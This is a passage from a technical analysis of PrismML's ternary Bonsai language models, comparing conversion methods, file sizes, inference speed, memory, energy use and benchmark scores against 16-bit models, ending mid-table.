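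On the five tests, Qwen3-8B fell from 71.57 to 61.76 and Qwen3-4B from 68.25 to 57.06. For the 4B model, CAT-Q therefore recovered about 17 of the 28 points lost with fixed formulas. Larger models of the same type lost fewer points, and Qwen3-32B fell from 76.43 to 71.19. The conversions took between 1 and 60 hours on eight A100 data-centre chips.

More data would probably have helped, since doubling the number of passages raised the 4B model's score from 57.06 to 58.80. The 4B model scored only 2 points higher with 128 weights per scale, as in Ternary Bonsai, than with one scale for each channel of a weight matrix. Reducing the group size to 64 added just 0.2 points.

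Wang and colleagues say their method, CAT-Q, needs 100,000 times fewer training tokens than BitNet. That is fair for the conversion alone, although CAT-Q goes through its million tokens 60 times. The comparison leaves out the tokens used to train Qwen3, the model that CAT-Q converts.

The comparison with Tequila is also doubtful. The scores for HellaSwag, one of the five tests, seem to come from papers that graded it differently: BitNet's score rises from 44.2 at 3.9 billion parameters to 61.5 at 7 billion, while its score on an easier science test falls. The better CAT-Q version of Qwen3-4B averages 58.8 across all five tests, against 57.6 for Tequila's 3B model. Without HellaSwag, Tequila's smaller model leads by 60.4 to 59.8.

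Malik and colleagues converted Qwen3-8B with even less data, 64 passages or about 131,000 tokens, on one gaming graphics card with 12 GB of memory. They had used quantisation-aware training for an earlier model, Cloe, but this time they used an existing method called TWLA, which has three main steps. It first rotates the weight matrices, which makes the weights easier to round. It then rounds them, giving the most important weights a second ternary value to correct the error of the first. Finally, a procedure called GPTQ adjusts other weights to compensate for the rounding errors.

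Their converted model averaged 64.6 on eight tests, against 72.4 for the original. Perplexity rose by 32% on WikiText-2, the source of the 64 passages, and by 37% and 39% on two other collections. They also converted Qwen3-4B under the same conditions. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, the 8B model kept 78.5% of its original score and the 4B model kept 69.6%. With only two sizes and one run of each, this is weak evidence that larger models lose less in conversion, but Wang and colleagues' results also suggest this.

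### Why one "ternary" file takes 8.24 GiB

Malik and colleagues' file is 8.24 GiB (8.85 GB). This is more than half the size of the 16-bit model and larger than an ordinary 4-bit version, although they report a precision of about 1.64 bits for the converted weights.

The model file takes up 8.85 GB, partly because only the matrices inside the layers were converted. The embeddings and the output layer stay at 16 bits and take up about 2.49 GB. This leaves 6.36 GB for the 6.95 billion converted weights, an average of 7.3 bits each. The figure of 1.64 bits counts only the ternary values, at 1.585 bits for every weight and another 1.585 for the 3.6% that have a second value. It omits the scales, the offsets, the data for the rotations, and the masks that sort the weights into four classes of importance. These and the way the file packs the values must account for almost 5 GB.

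Even with perfect packing, at 1.64 bits per converted weight, the model would take 3.9 GB, 1.8 times as much as PrismML's 2.18 GB file. The difference comes mostly from the 16-bit embeddings and output layer.

### What PrismML has disclosed

The table compares the published methods with PrismML's result. Each project used different tests, so scores aren't comparable across rows, and even the size of the losses is only a rough guide.

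| Ternary model | Starting point | Text used for ternary training or conversion | 16-bit score | Ternary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | None | 4 trillion tokens | None | 54.2 |
| Tequila 3B | Llama 3 | 10 billion tokens | Not in the comparison | 57.6 |
| CAT-Q | Qwen3-8B | 1 million tokens | 71.6 | 61.8 |
| Malik and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 131,000 tokens | 72.4 | 64.6 |
| Ternary Bonsai 8B | Qwen3-8B | Undisclosed | 79.3 | 75.5 |

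By PrismML's own measurements, its model lost 3.8 points, compared with 9.8 for CAT-Q and 7.8 for Malik and colleagues' model. The most comparable test is MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Malik and colleagues' model lost 14.6 points on it, and PrismML's lost 10.4 on a revised version, MMLU-Redux. If these figures are a fair guide, PrismML either has a better way of converting models with little data or trains them for much longer.

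PrismML has said very little about the conversion, though it has disclosed the base model, the weight format, which parts are ternary and the test scores. In March it described itself as "built on proprietary Caltech intellectual property" and reported that its 1-bit 8B model was "trained using Google v4 TPUs", which are Google's AI chips. It did not say how many chips it used or for how long.

PrismML has also released whitepapers on its models. Its description of the Ternary Bonsai 8B whitepaper mentions the 1.58-bit representation, the group scales and benchmark results, but not training. Its descriptions of the whitepapers on the 1-bit 8B model and the 27B models mention a "training approach", but summaries of these papers don't include a training recipe.

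bopi-bot's *1-bit Bonsai 8B* (2026) reports that the 1-bit paper gives no training details and doesn't disclose the compression algorithm. This summary is not very reliable, since its table puts many scores next to the wrong tests. For the 27B models, PrismML promised "full technical details of our compression" in the whitepaper. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* summarises that paper at length, including the weight format, the tests and the speed measurements, but names no conversion algorithm, training data or amount of computing. A summary can leave things out, so this doesn't prove that the details are missing from the paper. Still, the algorithm, data and computing costs appear to be unpublished.

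It isn't clear which kind of method PrismML uses. bopi-bot calls it post-training quantisation because it starts from the finished Qwen3-8B, but PrismML could still have done a long period of quantisation-aware training afterwards. PrismML's statement that it trained the 1-bit model fits this possibility. The statement could also fit a short calibration like CAT-Q's, which involves training in a loose sense and could run on the same chips.

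In Ternary Bonsai 8B, 38% of the weights are zero. If weights follow a bell curve, the rounding rule used for BitNet turns 31% of them into zeros, and the rule with the smallest possible error turns 46% into zeros. The 38% could come from a different rule, from training, or from weights that don't follow a bell curve, so the published weights don't settle how the model was converted.

### Research by Hassibi's group

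Babak Hassibi, PrismML's chief executive, has published mathematical work on low-bit models with colleagues at Caltech. In *One-Bit Quantization and Sparsification for Multiclass Linear Classification via Regularized Regression*, Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2024) studied models that sort inputs into classes with a single layer of weights and have more weights than training examples. Many sets of weights can fit the examples in such a model, which leaves some freedom to choose a set that is easy to compress.

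They made this choice by adding a penalty during training. A strong penalty on the largest weight produces solutions that work almost as well with only one bit per weight. A strong penalty on the total size of the weights makes many of them zero. In both cases, the model could often perform almost as well as the best one in their analysis.

In *One-Bit Quantization for Random Features Models*, Akhtiamov, Ghane and Hassibi (2025) proved that replacing the weights in all but the last layer of a multi-layer network with one-bit values causes no loss of accuracy as the network becomes infinitely wide. The result depends on the hidden layers having random, untrained weights. Random signs can replace other random numbers because the layer's outputs keep the same relevant statistics. Only the last layer is trained, and it stays at full precision.

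A language model is very different because its hidden layers contain what it has learned, so replacing their weights can destroy knowledge. In Ternary Bonsai, the last layer is ternary too. Neither paper converts a language model or uses ternary weights. Looking for an easily compressed solution among many good ones would suit PrismML's purpose, and the company may well have developed the idea further, but that is a guess. The two papers don't describe PrismML's method.

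### Using and fine-tuning the weights

Outsiders can run and modify Ternary Bonsai, but they can't repeat the conversion or apply it to other models to test PrismML's claim that the method is "architecture-agnostic".

The secrecy about data also makes the test scores harder to interpret. On two of PrismML's six tests, the ternary 8B model scores slightly higher than Qwen3 8B. Chance or additional training on similar tasks could explain such small differences. Without knowing the data, outsiders can't separate the effects of compression from those of any new training, or check whether the training text included test material.

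Ternary Bonsai can be fine-tuned, or trained further for a particular purpose, without PrismML's method. The developer electroglyph has published a small software package for this, *ternary_QAT*, on PyPI. It starts from the version of Ternary Bonsai that stores the ternary weights as 16-bit numbers, and rounds the weights again whenever the model uses them during training. According to electroglyph, the results match PrismML's format bit for bit, so PrismML's whitepaper evidently described the format clearly enough for someone else to reproduce it.

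The package can train all the weights or use LoRA, which needs fewer resources because it freezes the weights and trains small additional matrices. To merge these matrices into the ternary model after training, the package makes them ternary, adds them to the frozen weights and rounds the sums back to ternary values. This rounding can erase small changes, so it makes sense to test the saved model as well as the one in training.

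Electroglyph advises a learning rate 10 to 50 times higher than for ordinary fine-tuning, and found 0.0007 to be about the lowest that works. The higher rate is probably needed because every weight starts exactly on one of its three levels. If the scale is 0.03 and the cut-off is half of that, a weight at 0 has to move by 0.015 before its ternary value changes. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. At 0.00002, a typical rate for ordinary fine-tuning, the change would take about 750 steps in the same direction, compared with about 21 at 0.0007.

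Developers who want to convert a different model have to use another method. Wang and colleagues have published the code for CAT-Q, and anyone with enough data and computing power can try quantisation-aware training with the original model as the teacher.

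## Speed, memory and energy use on real devices

A language model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then produces the answer one token at a time (decode). Ternary weights make decode several times faster on a laptop but hardly speed up prefill.

### Why decode gains more than prefill

A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before it can calculate with it. During decode, it fetches practically all the weights again for each token it produces, because its fast internal storage holds only a small part of the model. Each weight is used in just one multiplication and one addition per token, which take much less time than the fetching. Georganas and colleagues therefore describe decode for a single user as bandwidth-bound, meaning that its speed is limited by how much data memory can deliver per second. In that case, halving the size of the weights nearly halves the time per token.

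In prefill, the software has the whole prompt from the start, so it can fetch a weight once and use it for hundreds of tokens. The calculations therefore take longer than the fetching. A ternary model has as many weights as its base model and needs about as many calculations, so it processes a prompt at about the same speed.

### The arithmetic for an Apple M4 Pro

Apple's M4 Pro, a chip for laptops and small desktop computers, can move 273 GB of data to and from memory per second, according to Apple (2024). If every token requires all the weights, the highest possible decode speed is the bandwidth divided by the size of the model:

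- 273 / 16.38 ≈ 17 tokens per second for the 16-bit 8B model
- 273 / 2.18 ≈ 125 tokens per second for the ternary file for llama.cpp

The true ceilings are about 8% higher, because each token needs only one row of the embedding table.

PrismML measured the speeds with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer. The MLX figures come from PrismML's model card for *Ternary-Bonsai-8B-mlx-2bit*.

| 8B model on an M4 Pro | Size | Decode ceiling (tokens/s) | Measured decode (tokens/s) | Share of ceiling | Measured prefill (tokens/s) |
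|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, MLX | 16.38 GB | 17 | 16 | 96% | Not on the card |
| Ternary, MLX | 2.30 GB | 119 | 83 | 70% | 460 |
| Ternary, llama.cpp on the graphics cores | 2.18 GB | 125 | 76 | 61% | 455 |
| Ternary, llama.cpp on the processor cores | 2.18 GB | 125 | 32 | 26% | 146 |

In MLX, the ternary model's file is 7.1 times smaller than the 16-bit model's, but the model runs 5.2 times as fast. The llama.cpp version's file is 7.5 times smaller, but it runs only 4.8 times as fast as the 16-bit model does in MLX.

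The ternary model's speedup is smaller than its reduction in size because some of the work for each token doesn't shrink with the file. The 16-bit model takes 62.5 milliseconds per token, and fetching its weights accounts for 60 of them. The ternary model in MLX takes 12 milliseconds, of which fetching accounts for 8.4. The other 3.6, almost a third of the total, go to work such as unpacking the weights, comparing the new token with earlier ones and starting each step of the calculation.

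Smaller models should gain less for the same reason, and the 4B model does. PrismML reports 133 tokens per second for the ternary version and 28 for the 16-bit one, a factor of 4.8. The ternary 4B model spends about 3.4 milliseconds per token on something other than fetching weights, nearly as much as the 8B model, so much of this time seems to be fixed overhead. Fixed overhead can't explain all of it, though, because the same calculation gives 6.3 milliseconds for the 16-bit 4B model and 2.5 for the 16-bit 8B model.

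Smaller weights save very little time in prefill. At 460 tokens per second, a 512-token prompt takes 1.1 seconds. Fetching the full 16-bit weights once takes 0.06 seconds, so even eliminating that fetch would save only about 5% of the time. This is consistent with PrismML's iPhone tests, in which its 1-bit 8B model generated text 3.1 times as fast as a 4-bit model but processed prompts only 1.08 times as fast.

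The speedup a user notices therefore depends on the task. At the MLX speeds, a 500-token answer to a 50-token question takes about 6 seconds with the ternary model and 31 with the 16-bit one, if both process prompts at 460 tokens per second. A 200-token summary of a 4,000-token document takes 11 seconds instead of 21, so the speedup drops from a factor of five to less than two.

### The claim that ternary models need no multiplications

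Multiplying by -1, 0 or +1 is trivial, so some developers conclude that ternary models can run without multiplication. In *Litespark Inference For CPUs*, Dade, Morri and colleagues (2026) make this argument for their software, which runs Microsoft's BitNet on ordinary processors.

On paper, Bonsai's ternary weight matrices need almost no multiplication. The shared scales require only about 59 million multiplications per token, compared with 7.6 billion for a 16-bit model of the same size.

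Ternary weights do not remove the multiplications in the attention step, where the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones by multiplying activations by other activations, none of which are ternary. In the 8B model, this takes about 295,000 multiplications for every earlier token. After 1,000 tokens of text, that is 295 million per new token, five times as many as the scales require. At the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, it is 19 billion, more than twice the number that ternary weights could save.

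In practice, current software doesn't avoid the multiplications in the weight matrices either. The small programs that do these calculations, known as kernels, typically work like this:

1. The kernel loads a block of packed weights and their scale from memory.
2. It unpacks the codes into -1, 0 and +1, in a number format that the chip can calculate with.
3. It multiplies these values by the inputs and adds up the products, using instructions that process many pairs at once.
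4. It applies the scale, either to each weight before step 3 or to the sum for the whole group afterwards.

Georganas and colleagues apply the scale before multiplying in one kernel and after multiplying in another. The first, for server processors, turns each weight into -s, 0 or +s in 16-bit form, then multiplies and adds. The second, for desktop and laptop processors, rounds the inputs to 8-bit integers, multiplies them by -1, 0 or +1, and applies the scale once per group.

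The kernels that Dade and colleagues call multiplication-free also multiply. They store each weight as an 8-bit integer and pass it to an instruction that, as the researchers describe it, performs 16 multiply-adds at a time. The researchers report 18 times the throughput of standard PyTorch on Apple chips, but PyTorch, a general-purpose program for running neural networks, is a weak baseline because it treats the ternary weights as ordinary numbers. Their memory figure of roughly 556 MB is inconsistent with 8-bit storage, which would take 2 GB for two billion weights.

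Kernels multiply because modern chips have fast circuits for multiplying and adding in a single step. The server kernel by Georganas and colleagues uses 17 instructions for every 32 weights, and only one of them is a multiply-add, so replacing it with an addition would still leave 17. llama.cpp's kernel for Apple's graphics chips takes the same approach, and *metal : add TQ2_0 support* lists "float ops over integer ops" among its optimisations. The densest packing adds multiplications, because compilade's method uses them to extract five weights from a byte.

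PrismML's full-size copy of the 8B model is further evidence that the speed comes from the small file. It stores the same ternary values as 16-bit numbers, and PrismML says it has none of the memory, speed or energy advantages.

Georganas and colleagues describe a program by Zhu and colleagues that only adds and subtracts, storing the positions of the non-zero weights and skipping the rest. On a 1.1-billion-parameter ternary model, its prefill was 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast as a standard library's. Its decode was slower, because replacing multiplication with addition doesn't reduce the time spent waiting for memory, and looking up scattered positions increases it.

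A chip built for ternary weights could replace multipliers with adders, which are smaller and use less energy. Prefill would benefit most, because calculation is its bottleneck. Decode would use less energy but wouldn't get much faster, since the weights would still have to come from memory. Processor instructions for unpacking the weights would also help. The server kernel needs one instruction to mark which weights in a block are non-zero, while the desktop and laptop kernel needs five because those processors lack a feature that the server processor has.

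### Intel's speed tests

Georganas and colleagues tested seven ternary models, including Bonsai models, on five Intel chips. Each test generated 256 tokens for a single user. They compared three pieces of software: PrismML's fork (modified copy) of llama.cpp, their own earlier 2-bit kernel, and a kernel for BITCOS, their storage layout that takes less space the more zeros a model has.

| Intel chip | Type | Measured bandwidth | BITCOS compared with Intel's 2-bit kernel |
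|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon Platinum 8592+ | Server processor, 64 cores | 245 GB/s | 10–18% faster |
| Core Ultra 9 285K | Desktop processor, 24 cores | 98 GB/s | 2–15% faster |
| Core Ultra 7 258V | Laptop processor, 8 cores | 108 GB/s | Slower on every model |
| Arc 140V | Graphics unit of the same laptop chip | 108 GB/s | 9–22% faster |
| Arc Pro B70 | Graphics card | 500 GB/s | 2–27% faster |

The ranges cover all seven models. Bonsai's gains were probably not the largest, because some of the other models have more zeros.

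The laptop processor is the exception because its eight cores can't unpack BITCOS as fast as the memory delivers it. Georganas and colleagues describe this with a simple formula. The time a core needs for 32 weights is

T = max(B / β, γ)

where B is the number of bytes the weights take up, β is the number of bytes that memory delivers to the core per clock cycle, and γ is the number of cycles the core needs for unpacking and calculating. With 40% zeros, B is 6.9 bytes in BITCOS. The faster type of core is the same in the desktop and laptop processors and has a γ of 5 cycles. In the desktop processor, 24 cores share the bandwidth and each fast core gets only 0.756 bytes per cycle, so fetching takes 9.1 cycles and a smaller file saves time. In the laptop processor, each fast core can get 3.2 bytes per cycle. Fetching then takes 2.1 cycles, but the core still needs 5, so a smaller file gains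 nothing and the more complicated unpacking costs time. In a test with one large matrix, BITCOS moved 19% less data than 2-bit codes on this processor but took about twice as long.

PrismML's fork was much slower than Intel's 2-bit kernel on some of these chips. On the desktop processor, Intel's kernel ran the Bonsai models more than twice as fast as the fork did with Q2_0, although both use 2 bits per weight and one scale for every 128 weights. On the graphics card, Intel's kernel was 1.46 to 2.12 times as fast. The two came within 5% of each other only on the laptop's graphics unit.

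The fork also includes TQ1_0, the layout with five weights per byte, which ran 1.66 to 1.68 times as fast as Q2_0 on the desktop processor and 1.91 to 2.44 times as fast on the laptop processor. TQ1_0's smaller size can explain a factor of at most 1.26. The rest must come from slow code for Q2_0. This fits PrismML's July 2026 documentation page, *Formats & Runtime Support*, which lists optimised ternary kernels for Intel-type processors as not yet available. TQ1_0 is still a poor fit for Bonsai's group scales, and Georganas and colleagues measured its speed but not the quality of its answers.

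Intel ran these tests of its own software on its own chips, and PrismML wrote its first ternary kernels for Apple hardware, so the results are a poor guide to how the fork compares with the best possible software on a Mac. They do show that on some Intel computers a better kernel would bring a larger gain than denser packing.

### The KV cache

For every token of text so far, the KV cache stores two lists of numbers from each layer, called keys and values, which the attention step uses. In the 8B model, each layer has 8 sets of keys and values with 128 numbers each. In FP16, at 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

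2 × 36 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes

or 144 KiB. At the maximum length of 65,536 tokens, the cache takes up 9.7 GB, over four times as much as the weights. Even at 16,384 tokens, the length that PrismML gives as native before a technique called YaRN extends it fourfold, the cache takes up 2.4 GB and is already larger than the ternary file.

| Length of text | KV cache | Ternary weights and cache | 16-bit weights and cache |
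|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.6 GB | 2.8 GB | 17.0 GB |
| 16,384 tokens | 2.4 GB | 4.6 GB | 18.8 GB |
| 65,536 tokens | 9.7 GB | 11.8 GB | 26.0 GB |

At full length, the ternary model therefore needs 2.2 times less memory than the 16-bit one, rather than 7.5 times less. The full length doesn't fit on a phone. Within the 6 GB limit on a 12 GB iPhone, the MLX version leaves room for about 25,000 tokens if nothing else needs the space. A 4-bit version of 5.5 GB would leave room for only about 3,400, so room for longer text is one of the most useful benefits of ternary weights on a phone.

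A long text also slows decoding, because the chip must read the cache as well as the weights for every new token. On an M4 Pro, the upper limit on decoding speed at full context length drops from 125 to 23 tokens per second for the ternary model and from 17 to about 10 for the 16-bit one. PrismML's tests don't show this slowdown because they used at most a few hundred tokens of text.

The size of the cache depends on the base model's design, and ternary weights don't shrink it. According to PrismML, the 27B model needs only 64 KiB per token, even though it has more than three times as many weights. Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 would halve its size but might reduce accuracy.

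### Speed on phones and energy use

On an iPhone 17 Pro Max, PrismML measured 27 tokens per second for decode and 363 for prefill with the ternary 8B model. A 16-bit 8B model doesn't fit on any iPhone, so PrismML used a 4-bit version for comparison, which generated 14 tokens per second. The ternary model was 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the ratio of the file sizes. A 4-bit 8B model takes up at least 4.1 GB, or 4.6 GB if its scales add half a bit per weight, which is 1.8 to 2 times the size of the ternary version. Fixed overhead matters less than on the Mac because the phone's memory is slower, so fetching the weights takes up more of the time.

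At 27 tokens per second, the model generates text faster than most people read. But generating 128 tokens takes less than 5 seconds, which is too short to tell whether the phone would slow down as it heats up.

The ternary model card gives no figures for energy use per token, but it states that PrismML estimated power on mobile devices rather than measuring it with hardware. The closest published figures are for the 1-bit 8B model, and PrismML marks the phone figures as approximate.

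| Device and software | 1-bit 8B model (mWh per token) | Comparison model (mWh per token) | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4 Pro, MLX | 0.074 | 0.415 (16-bit) | 5.6 times |
| M4 Pro, llama.cpp | 0.091 | 0.471 (16-bit) | 5.1 times |
| iPhone 17 Pro Max | about 0.068 | about 0.143 (4-bit) | 2.1 times |

On the Mac with MLX, the 1-bit model draws more power than the 16-bit model but uses less energy, because it finishes in an eighth of the time. Multiplying energy per token by tokens per second gives a power draw of about 35 watts for the 1-bit model, which PrismML measured at 131 tokens per second, and 24 watts for the 16-bit model. On the phone, the same calculation gives roughly 11 watts for the 1-bit model and 7 for the 4-bit model. Eleven watts is a lot for a phone, which is another reason to want a longer test.

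If the ternary model also draws 35 watts on the Mac, it uses about 0.12 mWh per token at 83 tokens per second. The 16-bit model uses 3.6 times as much. This ratio is only an estimate, but a value between three and four is plausible.

In its April press release, PrismML also claimed that the models would let data centres "significantly reduce energy consumption", but gave no measurements. The results from laptops and phones don't carry over directly, because a data centre usually generates text for many users at once. It can fetch a weight once and use it for all of them, much as in prefill. The more users share each fetch, the less the size of the weights matters for speed and energy. Small weights would still leave more memory for the users' KV caches, which could let each chip serve more people.

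### Which programs can run the models

At release, the ternary models ran in standard MLX on Macs and in its Swift version on iPhones and iPads. PrismML then published Q2_0 files for other computers, but standard llama.cpp couldn't read them. People had to install PrismML's fork, which at first supported only CPUs and Apple GPUs. By July 2026, the fork also had ternary kernels for Nvidia GPUs. Standard llama.cpp supported the 1-bit models by then, but standard MLX didn't.

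Many people run models through apps such as Ollama, which contain their own copy of llama.cpp and couldn't open the ternary files either. PrismML warned that software without suitable kernels would either fail to open a low-bit file or expand its weights to full size, losing the savings in memory and time without showing an error. The ready-made commands for standard llama.cpp and Ollama on the 8B model's download page also select the 16-bit file, so anyone who copies them downloads 16.38 GB instead of 2.18 GB and gets none of the benefits.

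Support has since improved, mostly for the newer models. The developers of standard llama.cpp added their own version of Q2_0, which other programs could then use. Mozilla.ai's release announcement, *llamafile v0.10.5*, lists Ternary Bonsai 27B among the models that llamafile can run now that its built-in llama.cpp code has been updated.

Standard llama.cpp has also supported the Q2_0 files of Bonsai 2 since October 2026. According to PrismML, older versions load these files without reporting an error but produce gibberish. PrismML stores the weights in a rotated form, so the software has to apply a matching transformation to the activations, which older versions don't do.

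Standard MLX runs both generations on a Mac. In April, MLX ran the 8B model 9% faster than llama.cpp, but PrismML now describes their speeds as comparable, with llama.cpp slightly ahead on the newer 27B model. In its documentation, PrismML still directs people to the fork for the April 8B file in Q2_0 format.

The models can also run inside a web browser. PrismML lists a browser demo that uses WebGPU, a standard that gives web pages access to the graphics chip. *Ternary-Bonsai-8B bonsai_tq_f32 for MLC/WebLLM*, by the outside developer welcoma, is an experimental conversion of the ternary 8B model for WebLLM, a program that runs language models on web pages. It uses 2-bit codes with 32-bit scales, which comes to 2.25 bits per weight and a download of about 2.3 GB.

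## Benchmark scores against 16-bit models

In PrismML's tests, the ternary 8B model keeps 95% of the average score of Qwen3 8B, its 16-bit base. The 4B model keeps 92% and the 1.7B model 88%. The 8B model follows instructions and solves simple maths problems about as well as its base, but it gets noticeably more knowledge questions wrong and is worse at using tools.

### The six tests

PrismML's averages come from six public benchmarks:

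- MMLU-Redux: multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, a corrected version of the older MMLU exam
- MuSR: multiple-choice questions about long invented stories, such as who committed a murder
- GSM8K: primary-school maths problems in words
- HumanEval+: short Python functions to write, which must then pass a set of checks
- IFEval: requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words
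- BFCL: requests that call for an outside tool, such as a weather service, where the model has to pick the right function and fill in its inputs

PrismML ran all the models on Nvidia H100 data-centre chips "under identical infrastructure, generation parameters, and scoring". It used the program vLLM to run the models and another, EvalScope, to put the questions and mark the answers. The shared set-up makes these scores easier to compare than those developers publish for their own models, which are often based on different prompts and marking rules.

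The scores should carry over from the H100 to phones and laptops. PrismML compared the packed 1.7B file with a full-size 16-bit copy of the same ternary weights. On about 10,000 tokens of text, both gave the same most likely next token every time. The model card calls the full-size copy the "FP16 baseline", which readers could mistake for Qwen3. The comparison shows that packing loses nothing, but it doesn't measure what the conversion from Qwen3 lost.

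### Testing without thinking mode

Qwen3 models can answer directly or first write out a long chain of reasoning, which Alibaba calls thinking mode. Thinking mode usually raises scores in maths, coding and logic but uses many more tokens.

PrismML almost certainly had thinking switched off. According to bopi-bot, PrismML tested the 1-bit 8B model and its rivals with thinking disabled and with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the token with the highest score. The ternary model cards don't mention thinking, but they list the same versions of vLLM and EvalScope, and their Qwen3 8B scores match on all six tests the ones PrismML published in March. PrismML therefore seems to have reused the March results and tested the ternary models in the same way.

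This makes the comparison with Qwen3 fair for direct answers, but Qwen3 8B would probably score higher than 79.3 if it could reason before answering. The ternary model might improve with reasoning too, though perhaps not by as much. A long chain of reasoning gives a compressed model more chances both to make mistakes and to notice them. Direct answers are the more realistic test on a phone, where the ternary 8B model, at 27 tokens per second, would need 74 seconds to write 2,000 tokens of reasoning.

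Greedy decoding is less realistic because PrismML recommends choosing tokens with some randomness for the 1-bit 8B model, at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7. Greedy decoding corresponds to a temperature of 0.

### Results for the 8B model

The last column is calculated from PrismML's scores, excluding BFCL. RNJ comes from the American company Essential AI, Ministral from the French company Mistral, and Olmo from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

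| Model | Size | MMLU-Redux | MuSR | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | IFEval | BFCL | Average | Average without BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.38 GB | 83.0 | 55.0 | 93.0 | 82.3 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 79.3 | 79.0 |
| Ternary Bonsai 8B | 2.18 GB | 72.6 | 56.2 | 91.0 | 77.4 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 75.5 | 75.8 |
| RNJ 8B | 16.63 GB | 75.5 | 50.4 | 93.7 | 84.2 | 73.8 | 61.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 |
| Ministral3 8B | 16.04 GB | 68.9 | 53.8 | 87.9 | 72.6 | 67.4 | 75.4 | 71.0 | 70.1 |
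| Olmo 3 7B | 14.60 GB | 72.0 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 79.3 | 87.1 | 38.4 | 70.9 | 77.4 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 8B | 1.15 GB | 65.7 | 50.0 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 79.8 | 65.7 | 70.5 | 71.5 |

The ternary model scores lower than Qwen3 8B by 10.4 points on MMLU-Redux, 7.1 on BFCL, 4.9 on HumanEval+ and 2 on GSM8K. It scores higher by 1.2 points on MuSR and 0.3 on IFEval. MMLU-Redux and BFCL account for more than 70% of the points lost.

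The ternary model retains 95% of Qwen3 8B's average score, but it fails 18% more often, on average 24.5% of the time compared with 20.7%. On MMLU-Redux, it gets 27.4% of answers wrong, over half again as many as Qwen3 8B's 17%. It retains 87% of Qwen3 8B's score on that test, but guessing among the four options would score about 25%. Counting only the points above guessing, it retains 82%.

The 1-bit model is weak on the same benchmarks, losing 17.3 points on MMLU-Redux and 15.3 on BFCL. Adding zero as a third weight value recovers more than half of the average loss.

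The drop on BFCL matters for anyone who wants the model to operate other software. The ternary model's score of 73.9 is still much higher than those of RNJ and Olmo, and nearly as high as Ministral's. But in its documentation, PrismML recommends the 8B models over the 27B ones for people who don't need "vision, tool calling, or 27B-scale reasoning".

### The claim of second place

The ternary 8B model's second place in PrismML's table depends on BFCL. Without that test, Olmo is second with 77.4 and Ternary Bonsai is third with 75.8, barely ahead of RNJ. Ternary Bonsai stays second if any one of the other five tests is left out instead.

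Olmo scored only 38.4 on BFCL, although it was ahead of Ternary Bonsai on three of the other five tests and practically level on a fourth. It may be bad at using tools, or it may have written its function calls in a form that the test software couldn't read, in which case the score reflects the set-up more than the model. PrismML's table doesn't show which explanation is right. The ranking with BFCL is more useful for an assistant that has to operate other programs, but it makes more sense to leave the test out when the model will be summarising documents or answering questions.

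The same thing happens in PrismML's larger table from March, which has eleven 16-bit models. Ternary Bonsai 8B would be ahead of ten of them with BFCL included in the average and nine with it left out. Without BFCL, on which GLM 4 9B scored 21.9, that model's average would rise from 65.7 to 74.5, close behind RNJ. Ternary Bonsai 8B is among the better models in this field either way, but its lead over several of them comes mostly from BFCL.

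### Results for the smaller models

PrismML compared the 4B model with four 16-bit models:

| Model | Size | MMLU-Redux | MuSR | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | IFEval | BFCL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.04 GB | 79.8 | 57.4 | 92.1 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Ministral3 3B | 6.86 GB | 77.5 | 56.5 | 91.4 | 69.5 | 73.1 | 71.3 | 73.2 |
| Ternary Bonsai 4B | 1.07 GB | 69.7 | 45.1 | 90.5 | 78.7 | 72.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
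| Gemma 3 4B | 7.76 GB | 66.0 | 46.3 | 89.8 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 65.1 | 67.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.43 GB | 65.5 | 48.9 | 80.1 | 52.4 | 78.3 | 60.9 | 64.4 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 4B | 0.57 GB | 58.7 | 41.4 | 87.3 | 71.3 | 69.6 | 48.0 | 62.7 |

The ternary 4B model scores 6.4 points lower than its base on average. The largest losses are 12.3 points on MuSR, 11.1 on BFCL and 10.1 on MMLU-Redux. On HumanEval+, it beats its base by 4.3 points and also scores higher than the ternary 8B model. Without HumanEval+, its lead over Gemma 3 4B shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.

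For the 1.7B model, PrismML gives these results:

| Model | Size | MMLU-Redux | MuSR | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | IFEval | BFCL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.44 GB | 66.8 | 50.1 | 83.1 | 57.3 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 66.6 |
| Ternary Bonsai 1.7B | 0.46 GB | 52.9 | 50.8 | 74.2 | 51.8 | 70.1 | 51.0 | 58.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai 1.7B | 0.24 GB | 43.2 | 45.1 | 66.3 | 45.1 | 63.0 | 34.9 | 49.6 |
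| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.19 GB | 47.5 | 41.5 | 64.1 | 30.5 | 62.8 | 41.7 | 48.0 |
| LFM2 1.2B | 2.34 GB | 52.9 | 25.4 | 62.2 | 36.0 | 77.5 | 26.4 | 46.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.00 GB | 43.2 | 37.0 | 64.4 | 40.2 | 61.9 | 26.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.47 GB | 47.2 | 29.2 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 47.7 | 30.8 | 39.9 |

The ternary model scores higher than four of the five 16-bit models, which fits PrismML's claim that it outperforms most of its class, but those four have considerably fewer parameters, between 0.6 and about 1.2 billion. Qwen3 1.7B, the only 16-bit model of the same size, scores 8.1 points higher than the ternary model. The gap is especially large on BFCL, at 20.8 points.

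Smaller models lose more, and the same pattern appears in the 1-bit models:

| Size | Qwen3 average | Ternary average | Ternary retention | 1-bit average | 1-bit retention |
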